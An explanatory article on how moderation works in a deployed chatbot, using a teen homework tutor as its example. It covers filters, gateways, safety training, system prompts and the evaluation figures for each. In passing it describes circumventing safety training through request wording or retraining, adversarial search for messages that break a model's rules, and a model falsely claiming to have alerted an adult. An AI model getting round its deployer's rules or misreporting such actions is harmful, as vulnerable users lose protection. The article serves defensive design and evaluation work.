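# What controls content moderation in a deployed language model

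## What decides what a deployed language model says and blocks?

A language model is a program that continues text, and a chatbot is a product built around one. Content moderation in a chatbot means keeping some content out of the conversation, answering some requests with special care, and acting when a user seems to be at risk. Different people control the parts of the system that contribute to this. The model developer, which is the organisation that trained the model, shaped how it tends to answer. The deployer, which is the person or organisation that puts the model into a product, writes the model's instructions, chooses the software around it, and decides what, if anything, checks the text going in and coming out.

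"Moderation" can also mean using a language model to judge what people post on a forum or review site. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models that label text against a written policy, and it offers them for both jobs. A developer can use them to classify the messages and answers in a chat product, or to find forum posts about cheating in a video game and product reviews that look fake. On a forum, the offending text already exists, and the usual remedy is to take it down. A chat product writes half of the conversation itself, so it can withhold a bad answer before anyone reads it, but it then has to give the user some other reply. The subject here is the moderation of a product's own conversations. A model that judges other people's posts well may still have nothing checking its own answers.

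A small education company might deploy a homework chatbot for teenagers using an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Some of these models run on modest hardware. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller of those two models runs on systems with as little as 16GB of memory. The company's moderation policy is its written rules on what it allows, what it blocks and what needs a special response. The policy bans sexual content and instructions for self-harm. It allows questions about health and history, including uncomfortable ones about contraception or genocide. When a pupil seems suicidal, it requires a supportive reply and an alert to a responsible adult.

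English schools could reasonably ask a supplier for something close to this. In the January 2026 version of its *Generative AI* product safety standards, the Department for Education expects learner-facing products to reliably keep harmful content from pupils, record prompts and responses, detect mentions of suicide or self-harm, direct distressed pupils to human help, and alert the school's safeguarding lead. The department accepts that companies further up the supply chain must meet some of the standards, but it holds the supplier that deals with the school responsible for assuring that they are met.

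### The path of one message

Suppose a pupil types that she has an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* due tomorrow and that she doesn't want to be here any more. The play ends in two suicides, so the topic may come up in ordinary homework. But she may also be disclosing suicidal feelings, or only complaining about school.

Her message goes first to a gateway, a program configured by the deployer that sits between users and the model and can check, change, log or refuse what passes through it. The gateway examines what a message means only if the deployer attaches checks that do so. LiteLLM's *Guardrails*, the documentation of one such gateway, lists four modes for a check: before the model call, alongside it, after it, or logging-only, which records the result but never blocks. The deployer can switch a check on for every request. Otherwise it runs only when a request names it or when the deployer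 has tied it to the caller's key or team.

The input check comes next, if there is one. It may be a list of forbidden words or a safety classifier (also called a guard model), which is separate from the model that answers and labels a text as allowed or not. The deployer chooses the check and often sets its threshold, the score above which a result counts as a violation. A word list matches only characters, so it would block an innocent essay question that contained the word "suicide" but miss "I don't want to be here any more". A classifier processes meaning, within the limits of its training. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*, which describe a toolkit for building such checks, show some that call a language model to validate or alter the user's message.

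If the message gets through, software adds it to the conversation so far and places the system prompt in front. The system prompt contains the deployer's instructions to the model, which here might describe the tutoring job and repeat the bans from the policy. A chat template then combines everything into a single text, with markers showing where each speaker's words begin and end. The template normally comes with the model, though the deployer can supply another. It formats the text without checking its content. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes the result as "still just a sequence of tokens", which are the fragments of text that a model processes. If the template leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the pupil's message instead of replying to it.

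This joining matters for moderation because the model receives the deployer's rules and the pupil's words as one text. The markers indicate each message's rank. In the format OpenAI designed for its gpt-oss models, the deployer's instructions sit in a "developer" message, which outranks the user's message when the two conflict. But the template only labels the messages, and whether the model follows the higher-ranking instruction depends on what it learned in training.

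An inference server, such as vLLM or Ollama, is software that loads a model, feeds it text and returns its output to other programs. It usually also applies the chat template, and vLLM's *OpenAI Compatible Server* states that chat requests fail with an error if there is no template. The deployer sets the server's options. Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* lists typical ones, which control how random the output is, how much text the model can use as context, how long an answer can be and which strings end it. A stop string can cut an answer short, but it works by matching characters, and none of these settings depends on what the answer means.

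Inside the server, the underlying model processes the meaning of the pupil's words and the deployer's instructions together, and composes the reply one token at a time. The deployer chose this model and could retrain it, since the weights are open, but most of its behaviour comes from the developer. This includes its safety training, which makes it more likely to refuse, or to handle carefully, what the developer's policy disallows. That policy may not match the deployer's. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to follow its own safety policies by default, and it cautions that some deployers will have to add safeguards to match the protections around its hosted products. The model may answer the pupil's message with care, or it may explain Act 5 and leave the rest unaddressed.

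A gpt-oss model also writes its reasoning in one channel and its answer in another. OpenAI tells deployers not to show users the reasoning, because the model's training did not hold it to the same safety standards as the answer. The pupil will see the reasoning unless ordinary code removes it.

An output check can now examine the answer. Like the input check, it is configured by the deployer and may be a word list or a classifier. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes output checks as filtering, editing or blocking a response before it reaches the user. It adds further stages for products that retrieve documents or call tools, which the homework chatbot does not do. Many chat products stream their answers, sending each piece as the model writes it, so a violation can reach the user before an output check runs. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* documents a gateway where, by default, a deployer's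 own after-the-call check runs on a streamed answer only after the last piece has reached the user, so it can record a violation but not prevent it. To block in time, the deployer has to write a check that handles the pieces as they arrive, or use one of the built-in checks that hold the text back until it passes.

The pupil sees the model's answer, an edited version of it, or a message the deployer wrote in advance. The Department for Education expects a blocked pupil to get an immediate explanation in language suited to her age. The system then writes a log entry, which doesn't require interpreting the text, and the deployer decides what the log includes.

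After a flag, a system can block content, replace an answer, alert a person or suspend an account, but someone has to program each of these enforcement actions. The model can urge a pupil to talk to a teacher, but it can alert the school's safeguarding lead only if the deployer has connected it to something that sends alerts and the lead's contact details are correct. The Department for Education wants products to collect these details during set-up and confirm them before activation.

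### Why "base model" misleads

People often call the model inside a product its base model, but the phrase has two conflicting meanings. In machine learning, a base model is one that has been pre-trained on a huge body of text but not yet tuned for conversation. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral-7B, from which different teams made two chat models with different formats. A base model in this sense has had no safety training. For someone building a product, the base model is whatever model they start from. Ollama uses the phrase this way in its configuration file, where the first line "defines the base model to use". Its example is llama3.2, which comes with a template for system, user and assistant messages and is clearly ready to chat.

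So "the base model handles moderation" is false if "base model" has its machine-learning meaning, but may be partly true if it has its product-building meaning. Someone who hears that base models have no safeguards could also wrongly conclude that the chat model inside the homework product will never refuse anything. "Underlying model" avoids this confusion because it means the model inside the product, whatever training that model has had.

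### Tendencies and enforced rules

When a model refuses to write sexual content, the refusal is text that the model generates. How likely it is to refuse depends on the wording of the request, the earlier conversation and, under most sampling settings, chance. Safety training can make refusal very likely, and a system prompt can also change the odds, but neither stops the content from reaching the pupil if the model complies.

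An enforced rule is a program that acts whenever a condition holds, whatever the model has written. A simple example in LiteLLM's documentation checks the model's answer for the word "coffee" and, if it finds it, raises an error, which the caller receives instead of the answer. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, which covers filters around the company's hosted Gemini models, likewise calls safety filters "a guardrail, not an instruction". Separate classifiers on Google's servers score the prompt and the response, and the system withholds the text when a score reaches the deployer's threshold.

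An enforced rule works only as well as the condition that triggers it. The coffee rule, as written, is case-sensitive, so an answer that began "Coffee is a drink" and never used the word again would pass. A classifier makes subtler mistakes, either missing a violation or flagging acceptable content. Enforcement guarantees that the system acts on a flag, but not that the flag is right. A deployer who says "we block self-harm instructions" has usually established only that the system blocks what the check recognises.

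### Four tests of a control

Four questions show how much a given control can do for the homework chatbot.

1. Does it see the content?
2. Does it apply the deployer's own policy?
3. Can it change the outcome when the model does not cooperate?
4. Does it leave a record from which errors can be counted?

An input check does not examine the model's answer. LiteLLM lets a deployer restrict a check to non-streamed requests. If the product later starts streaming its answers, that check stops running, although it still appears in the configuration.

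A control that has access to everything can still apply someone else's rules. Google's configurable filters let the deployer choose how strict to be within each category, but Google defines the categories. Its "sexually explicit" category includes references to sexual acts, so the filter could catch a question about contraception that the homework policy allows. No category corresponds to "reply supportively and tell an adult".

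The third question separates tendencies from enforced rules. It also identifies checks that look like enforcement but only monitor the text. Even an accurate check fails this question if it only logs its results, or if it runs after the call and the streamed answer is already on the pupil's screen.

The fourth is about finding out later how often the system was wrong, which depends on small settings. On the Gemini service, a deployer can stop a filter from blocking either with a setting that still returns ratings with each response or with one that turns the filter off and returns none. A model's refusal arrives as ordinary text with no verdict attached, so counting refusals means reading or classifying the answers afterwards. A log that keeps only blocked messages lets the deployer count false alarms but not misses. To find misses, such as the pupil's unnoticed remark about not wanting to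 be here, the deployer also has to keep the conversations that passed and have someone check a sample of them.

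## How far can a deployer rely on the model's own safety training?

If the education company adds no filters to its homework chatbot, a pupil who writes that she doesn't want to be here any more still has some protection, because the developer trained the model to handle such messages with care. A deployer using a good recent model might reasonably consider relying on that training alone, but whether it is enough depends on how often the training fails and whose rules the model learned.

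### What safety training changes

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, choosing one, and repeating. Pre-training first sets those probabilities, and at that stage the model will continue a request for self-harm instructions the way similar text tends to continue. In safety training, the developer then collects requests that its policy covers, pairs them with answers it approves of, and adjusts the model's parameters to make such answers more probable. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them against the policy, and further adjustments strengthen the tendencies that produced high-scoring answers.

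For the gpt-oss models, OpenAI used a form of safety training called deliberative alignment, in which the training examples include reasoning that refers to the policy, so the models learn to work through the relevant rules before they answer. OpenAI also limited what the models know by filtering harmful material, and in particular hazardous knowledge about biology, out of the pre-training text. Safety training instead affects how the models tend to use what they know.

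Developers can train models to do more than refuse. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions, reply supportively and steer the person towards help. In the UK, ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to Samaritans, a helpline charity. With GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, OpenAI added a method called safe completions, in which the model gives as much help as the policy allows. This may mean a general answer without the dangerous detail.

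Safety training leaves the model with a set of tendencies. The model may reproduce parts of the policy in its reasoning, but it contains no file of rules that a deployer could open and edit.

### The case for relying on it

Safety training comes with the model, so a deployer can't forget to attach it as they might a filter. It needs no separate service and adds no separate charge. It also shapes the answer as the model writes it, so it takes effect before any of a streamed reply reaches the pupil.

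A well-trained model can also take account of context, responding differently to an essay question about *Romeo and Juliet* and to the worrying remark that follows it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of this ability, using conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, though the whole conversation may. Astra, the company's newest flagship model, did significantly better on these tests than its predecessor. OpenAI also found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones, which matters to a homework product that has to answer questions about contraception and genocide.

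Google's Gemini service relies on the model's own safety training by default. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the service's adjustable filters are off unless the deployer turns them on, because of "the model's inherent safety", and the model's ordinary behaviour is enough for most uses. Google doesn't rely on training alone for the worst harms. It keeps some protections that no deployer can switch off, such as those against content that endangers children.

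The best evidence for this position comes from estimates of how often a model would break policy in real use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that, in every 100,000 replies, about 8.6 would break the company's harassment policy, about 70 would contain disallowed sexual content, and about 20 would be disallowed responses on mental health. These figures cover the model's replies before any filter acts on them.

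For a general assistant, those rates are low. They come from text conversations with ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and OpenAI cautions that its automatic labels may be imprecise for behaviour this rare. At the same rate, a homework chatbot that wrote 100,000 replies a month would produce about 70 with disallowed sexual content. Pupils may ask for such content more often than ChatGPT's users do, or much less often, and the company would have to check its own chatbot's conversations to find out.

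### How models score on easy and hard requests

The safety scores of the gpt-oss models, which the homework company could run itself, depend heavily on the test. OpenAI tested the models with two sets of requests for disallowed content. The standard set is fairly straightforward, and recent models score so close to perfect on it that OpenAI says it no longer gives a useful signal. The harder set, Production Benchmarks, has conversations with many turns that look more like real use. For both sets, a language model grades the answers, and the score is the share that did not break OpenAI's policy. The results below are from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (October 2025).

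| Type of request | gpt-oss-120b, standard set | gpt-oss-120b, harder set | gpt-oss-20b, standard set | gpt-oss-20b, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit, non-violent | 1.000 | 0.692 | 0.983 | 0.656 |
| Illicit, violent | 1.000 | 0.817 | 1.000 | 0.744 |
| Self-harm: intent / instructions | 0.995 (combined) | 0.950 / 0.910 | 0.984 (combined) | 0.893 / 0.899 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.971 | 0.866 |
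| Threatening harassment | not scored separately | 0.832 | not scored separately | 0.819 |

On non-violent illicit requests, the larger model had a perfect score on the set of plain requests, but about 31 in 100 of its answers broke the policy on the harder set. OpenAI designed the second set to be hard, so this is not the model's failure rate with ordinary users. The result does show that a perfect score on plain requests is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a long or ambiguous conversation. A small company would probably choose the smaller model because it needs less memory, but that model did worse than the larger one on the harder set in every row of the table.

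The scoring also passes any answer that contains nothing disallowed. A curt refusal to a suicidal pupil could therefore count as a success, even though the homework policy requires a supportive reply and an alert to an adult.

OpenAI's 2026 models still make mistakes on hard cases. In OpenAI's July tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 on non-violent illicit behaviour, 0.945 on self-harm and 0.708 on graphic or gratuitously gory content. Terra and Luna, the two cheaper models in the same family, scored 0.600 and 0.585 on gory content. The difference between these scores and the gpt-oss scores isn't a reliable measure of progress, because OpenAI changes its policies, graders and test conversations over time.

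Scores within one table are comparable, and they don't rise steadily with each version. On self-harm, GPT-5.2 scored 0.961, GPT-5.4 scored 0.987, GPT-5.5 fell to 0.917, and Sol recovered part of the drop. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra did at least as well as Sol across its safety evaluations. A hosted model's behaviour on a sensitive subject can therefore change with a new version. A deployer that runs gpt-oss keeps the same model, but OpenAI can't fix a copy that someone has already downloaded.

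Hard test sets are also a poor guide to what will change in live use. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered predictions in advance for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, using replayed conversations like those behind the GPT-5.6 forecast. Among behaviours whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Predictions from challenging prompts were right 54% of the time, which is close to chance. A deployer who wants to know how the model will behave with its own users needs conversations from those users, or very similar ones.

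### The developer's policy is not the deployer's

These scores all measure agreement with OpenAI's rules, but the homework company has its own. Where the company's rules are stricter, the model may comply with a request that the company forbids and still be working as its developer intended. Where they are more permissive, the model may refuse a legitimate question. Google gives the example of a deployer writing video game dialogue, who may want to allow more content that a filter would rate as dangerous. A history teacher might want the same for a lesson on how propaganda prepared people for genocide.

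A developer has to choose defaults that suit a wide range of users. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had historically specified "a single ideal model behavior for all of our users", and had begun adding protections for those it knew to be under 18. A year later, it published separate scores for how well its models met its standards for teenagers, which are stricter about sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance on the chatbot and age-restricted goods. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a set of August updates, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 on self-harm under those standards but 0.808 on eating disorders, compared with 0.635 for the June version of ChatGPT's model.

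OpenAI's general table has no row for eating disorders. A company that chose a model from that table could miss that the model gave a disallowed answer to nearly one in five of the hard teenage cases on that subject. Because those cases are difficult, the figure isn't a rate for ordinary pupils. But a school would want to know about the problem, which became visible only when OpenAI wrote a policy for teenagers and tested the model against it.

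The protections for teenagers also depend on knowing the user's age. OpenAI applies them in ChatGPT when it believes a user may be under 18. A downloaded model has only the text it is given, and a pupil's question about calorie targets may read just like an adult's. The deployer can describe its users and rules in the system prompt, but then it relies on the model's ability to follow instructions as well as the model's safety training.

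### Fine-tuning can weaken refusals

A company that wants its chatbot to sound like a patient tutor could fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on new examples, perhaps a few thousand tutoring conversations. The tutoring style and the refusals depend on the same parameters. Each adjustment to those parameters makes the new examples more probable, but the process doesn't preserve the old refusals unless the company also includes examples of them. If the tutor always helps in the new examples, fine-tuning gives the model no training in declining requests.

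OpenAI's October report contains a useful comparison, although OpenAI wasn't studying this problem. It trained the gpt-oss models further to label content against a written policy, producing the two gpt-oss-safeguard models. OpenAI advises against using these as chatbots, but tested them in that role in case someone did. On the harder set, the score for self-harm intent fell after the extra training from 0.950 to 0.864 for the larger model and from 0.893 to 0.835 for the smaller one. The larger model's score for threatening harassment fell from 0.832 to 0.767.

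Some scores rose after retraining, including the smaller model's score on sexual content involving minors, which went from 0.866 to 0.967. OpenAI describes the retrained models as generally on par with the originals, with some minor degradations. That description seems generous for self-harm intent, where the larger model's share of disallowed answers rose from 5% to nearly 14%.

The standard set would have hidden this, because the larger model's combined self-harm score there rose from 0.995 to 1.000. A company that retested its fine-tuned tutor with plain requests could easily conclude that the tuning had made it safer.

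This is one developer's experience with one kind of tuning, and labelling content is very different from tutoring. It shows that further training for a harmless purpose can be accompanied by weaker safety behaviour, but the homework company can't use it to predict how large the effect would be. Fine-tuning can also strengthen safety behaviour. OpenAI points out that deployers can train gpt-oss to resist attacks they encounter, and the homework company could add examples of the replies its own policy requires. It would need to repeat the hard tests after each round of training. Some people will also try to defeat safety training, through the wording of their requests or by retraining an open-weight model, and determined ones can succeed.

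### Behaviour can drift in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It gave the example of a model that correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

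A likely reason is that the model bases each reply on the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. After two hundred messages in which it has been agreeable and intimate, another agreeable reply fits the pattern, and that pattern competes with what it learned about risk in training. A homework chatbot that a pupil uses every evening in one continuous chat would create the same conditions.

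About a week after the admission, OpenAI announced plans in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models and introduce parental controls. By late October, it had updated ChatGPT's default model and was moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. On a separate test of more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated grading rated the updated model 91% compliant, up from 77% for the previous version.

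Such figures depend on a judgement about what makes a good answer, and experts sometimes disagree. Clinicians who rated answers in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a second model that writes short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations in rare, high-risk cases, which ChatGPT can use later to recognize warning signs spread across separate chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) also reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gives no starting rate, so the rate could have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

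The August 2026 results suggest that the problem is smaller but not solved. In OpenAI's test, a simulated user keeps up a long, deliberately difficult conversation, and OpenAI checks every reply instead of only the last. On self-harm, the share of acceptable replies rose from 0.852 in May's version of the model to 0.967 in June's, then fell to 0.901 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI saw no matching increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate why the two results differed. The result with real users is reassuring, but a deployer still can't assume that a fix in one version will carry over to the next.

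### What a hosted product adds

Several of these repairs are in the software around the model, which routes conversations elsewhere and carries summaries between chats. ChatGPT also has classifiers that block replies that go against the model's safety training, although OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that they sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let it through. A downloaded model does not come with this second check.

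The gpt-oss model card warns that deployers will need extra safeguards like these in some contexts. OpenAI called the document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems and decide how to keep them safe. It released the models on 5 August 2025, three weeks before it described the problem with long conversations. The homework company would therefore be running a model that predates the later repairs.

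In later releases, OpenAI adds safeguards around the trained model. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, classifiers monitor the model's internal activity in sensitive domains and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Other systems scan certain conversations or look for unsafe patterns across several. Much of this is meant to prevent cyberattacks and biological weapons, which a homework product can mostly ignore. But when GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on disallowed sexual content in August 2026 than the model it replaced (0.914 against 0.970), OpenAI pointed to an additional system-level measure meant to keep graphic erotic material from reaching users. The homework policy also bans that material, and a company relying only on gpt-oss would have no equivalent safeguard.

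### Why a polite refusal is so persuasive

Safety training clearly passes only one of the four tests of a control, the one about access to the content. The model processes the whole conversation that the software gives it, unlike a filter that checks single messages, but it has no access to earlier chats unless something supplies them. The model applies the developer's policy. Safety training works only through the model's cooperation, so it can't change the outcome when the model fails to cooperate.

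Safety training also leaves no record of errors, since the model doesn't label its refusals or harmful answers. OpenAI has to estimate its own models' failures with separate labelling software, which will also flag some safe conversations if it is sensitive enough to find most unsafe ones.

A trial doesn't reveal any of this. When someone at the company types a request for self-harm instructions, the chatbot declines, expresses concern and suggests a helpline. Its fluent, reasoned reply makes it look as if the product has applied a rule. But even the smaller gpt-oss model scores above 0.98 on blunt requests typed into an empty chat, and the tester is unlikely to spend three weeks building a friendly relationship with the chatbot before asking.

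When OpenAI allowed limited in-house use of an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, it also found unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had missed. It concluded that test conditions "will never perfectly match" actual use, and that testing has to be combined with monitored deployment and the ability to step in.

Passing a small trial is weak evidence that a model is safe. If the company tried 20 difficult requests, a model that fails one such request in 20 would still handle all of them well about 36% of the time, if failures were independent. Trying the product on real pupils for a few days may not help much, because difficult requests can be rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a trial of 200 messages has about a 90% chance of including none. To be 95%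 confident that the model fails fewer than one difficult request in 1,000, the company would need to see it handle about 3,000 in a row without a failure, and would have to repeat the test whenever it fine-tuned or replaced the model.

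## What can instructions in the system prompt control?

The homework company can't edit the rules that OpenAI trained into gpt-oss, but it can write its own rules into the system prompt in an afternoon. In a product with no other checks, the system prompt is the only part of the running system that contains the company's policy. How much these rules control depends on why the model treats them as instructions.

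### Where a system prompt gets its authority

The system prompt's priority over the user's messages is "not directly programmed but learned", according to *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025). People often compare this priority to administrator privileges on a computer, but a model has no equivalent of the operating system's permission check, which stops a pupil from deleting the administrator's files on a school computer.

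Some developers train their models to follow system prompts less thoroughly than others do. The chat template for DeepSeek's R1 model put the system prompt at the front of the conversation with no marker to identify it. Mu and colleagues took this to mean that following system prompts was not a major priority for DeepSeek, and R1 did poorly on many of their tests.

OpenAI trains its models to follow what it calls an instruction hierarchy. System messages outrank developer messages, which outrank the user's messages, which outrank text that comes back from tools such as a web search. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write this as a procedure. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible replies, and let $C_i$ be the set of replies that would satisfy the instructions of the role at rank $i$, starting from the top. Then, for each role in turn:

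$$B_i = B_{i-1} \cap C_i \ \text{ if that set is not empty; otherwise } \ B_i = B_{i-1}.$$

Suppose the company's developer message forbids descriptions of suicide methods. If a pupil asks for 100 words on Act 5 of *Romeo and Juliet*, some replies satisfy both the rule and her request, and the model should give one. If she asks for a list of methods, no reply satisfies both, so the model should ignore her request and follow the company's rule.

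The formula describes what a well-trained model should do, but the model doesn't compute any sets when it replies. Guo and colleagues trained it on thousands of small tasks. Each task had a high-ranking instruction, such as a ban on a word, and a short Python program that checked whether a reply obeyed it. A second model tried several versions of the user's message to find one that made the first model break the instruction, and training rewarded the replies that still obeyed it. In some tasks, the user's request only looked forbidden. One task's instructions included a password marked as not confidential, so refusing to reveal it counted as a failure. When the team left such tasks out, the model refused harmless requests much more often.

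The formula doesn't settle conflicts between two of the company's own rules, because they have the same rank. Guo and colleagues gave a monitoring model a version of the hierarchy in which the later of two equally ranked instructions takes priority. If a model learned the same convention, reordering the rules in its prompt could change its answer.

### A moderation prompt for the homework chatbot

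The company's system prompt might read:

> You are a homework tutor for pupils aged 13 to 17. Help with school subjects. If a pupil asks for anything else, say in one sentence that you only help with schoolwork. Answer factual questions about health and history, including contraception and genocide, in plain language that suits a teenager. Do not write sexual content. Do not describe methods of suicide or self-harm, even in a story or an essay. If a pupil may be thinking about suicide or self-harm, put the homework aside. Reply warmly, ask whether they are safe, and encourage them to talk to an adult they trust or to Samaritans. Follow these rules whatever the pupil tells you about their age, their teacher's permission or their reasons.

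The system prompt lets a company control more of a model's behavior with less effort than any other method. The company can use it to set its own policy, stricter or more permissive than the developer's, and to describe its users, for example by saying that they are teenagers. Besides preventing bad answers, as a filter can, the prompt can help the model write good ones in the right tone and at the right level. An edit takes effect as soon as the company deploys it, with no training run.

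Most requests to a homework chatbot will be easy to judge by these rules, and good models handle such requests well. In one benchmark that Mu and colleagues used, the system prompt contained the rules of a children's game or a simple security task. GPT-4o and o3-mini, two OpenAI models, made no mistakes when the user's message was harmless. The homework prompt should similarly make clear how to handle a request for a pizza recipe, a question about how the contraceptive pill works, or a blunt demand for an erotic story, which the model's safety training also discourages.

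The prompt works less well where its rules conflict. A teacher might ask the class to write Juliet's last diary entry. This is schoolwork, but Juliet stabs herself in the play, and the prompt bans descriptions of methods even in a story. How much detail is too much is left to the model's judgement, so two pupils in the same class may get different responses. The rule about suicidal pupils also depends on the model's judgement, because it is unclear whether "may be thinking about" covers the remark about not wanting to be here any more.

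If the company added "alert the safeguarding lead" to the prompt without connecting the model to an alert system, the model might tell a pupil that it had alerted someone when it had not. That would be worse than having no such rule, because the pupil could stop looking for help.

The prompt's rules are not enforced, but people can easily think they are because the prompt reads like a policy. A manager who finds "Do not write sexual content" in the product's configuration could reasonably believe that the product is unable to write it. Reading the log won't correct this belief, since the log shows the prompt and the reply but not whether any rule influenced the reply.

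### How often models break realistic prompts

Mu and colleagues built their main test from 14 system prompts based on real ones from OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat. They added an instruction to each prompt telling the assistant to stay on task, then wrote 239 test cases by hand. Some user messages fitted the prompt and others plainly conflicted with it, but none used technical tricks. In one case, the prompt describes an assistant that writes sales emails and turns down other topics. The user asks for an email to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, about cancelling a TV subscription. GPT-4o declined, but Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model wrote the email.

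GPT-4o passed 65% of these cases, o3-mini 83% and Llama 3.1 8B 47%. GPT-4o also graded the replies, and its grades matched the researchers' own labels on 94% of a sample of 134. About half of the cases added a list of banned words to the prompt, which made them harder. The scores therefore measure how well the models follow literal rules as well as the broader rules that make up most of a moderation policy.

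Another 504 cases tested whether a model would neglect its system prompt to carry on with an unrelated task. The researchers filled the conversation with 5, 10 or 20 worked examples of that task, either role-play or translation. GPT-4o passed 55% of these cases and o3-mini passed 82%. In a version of Llama that the researchers had trained themselves, examples spread over many turns became more distracting as their number grew. For example, if a pupil who has been practising French vocabulary types that she doesn't want to be here any more, a distracted model could translate her message instead of following its system prompt.

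Mu and colleagues also ran a stress test with no conflict or distraction. They took the prompt of a text adventure game and added 1 to 20 if-then rules, each requiring particular words under a particular condition. They then sent messages that triggered the rules and checked the replies with simple code. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 all followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates fell towards zero as the list grew. Real prompts in the researchers' collection had 5.1 rules on average, and the homework prompt has about ten.

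All five models are now old. The two that reason before answering, o3-mini and R1, generally did better than comparable models that don't, particularly at recalling the relevant rule from a long text. Reasoning helped o3-mini less when a user pressed it to break a rule.

### What newer models do with more rules

Guo and colleagues repeated some of these tests on GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. It scored about the same as o3-mini on the handwritten cases (0.82) and somewhat better on the distractors (0.88). After the extra hierarchy training, the scores rose to 0.89 and 0.95.

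Models still have trouble following long lists of rules in 2026. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays that followed 10 to 160 rules at once. Five rules covered structure, such as the number of paragraphs and the exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table shows the share of essays that obeyed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
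|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.919 | 0.825 | 0.312 | 0.019 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.938 | 0.750 | 0.238 | 0.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.850 | 0.594 | 0.119 | 0.000 |
| Qwen 35B | 0.725 | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| Qwen 27B | 0.588 | 0.350 | 0.094 | 0.006 |

An all-or-nothing score inevitably falls somewhat as rules are added, because the model has more chances to break one. But if Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each rule independently, at the same rate as it did with 10 rules, about 77% of its essays would still have followed all 40. In fact, 24% did, even though the added rules were of the easier kind. Either the longer list made the model worse at following each rule, or following some rules made it harder to follow others.

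This evidence comes from one preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its test was more demanding than a moderation prompt. Every rule in the test applied to every essay, whereas the homework rule on contraception matters only when someone asks about contraception. So a chatbot with 80 rules won't break its policy in every reply. But a company that adds a line to the prompt after each complaint can expect the older lines to become less reliable, and it should retest them.

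Eliav also tried putting the rules in the user's message instead of the system prompt. With 160 rules, two models followed them better this way, two followed them worse, and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. Placing a rule in the system prompt therefore doesn't reliably make a model follow it better, though the system prompt may have an advantage when instructions conflict.

How well a model follows a policy depends on the policy's structure as well as its length. Moderation rules tend to have exceptions, which have their own conditions. For example, a rule might ban sexual content except in factual health answers, which should leave out certain details for younger pupils. *IFHierBench* (2026) tested instructions nested in roughly this way. GPT-5.5 met all the requirements in 86.7% of cases when the instructions formed a flat list, but in only 49.3% with one level of nesting. Claude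 Opus 4.6 fell from 78.7% to 42.0%. The homework company would probably do better to write each case as a separate plain rule, even though this makes the list longer. It could then compare both versions on its own test conversations.

In a product for schools, the company may set some rules, a school may add its own, and a teacher may change a few for one lesson. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, studied this kind of case by labelling conflicting instructions within a single message with up to 12 levels of priority. Even the best models passed fewer than half of the 853 tasks, although none of the conflicts were presented as attacks. To pass, a model had to follow every instruction that took priority, often a dozen or more, so not all of the failures came from confusion about priority. But the software that assembles a prompt can resolve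 these conflicts before the model is involved. If the teacher's setting overrides the school's, the software can leave out the school's version.

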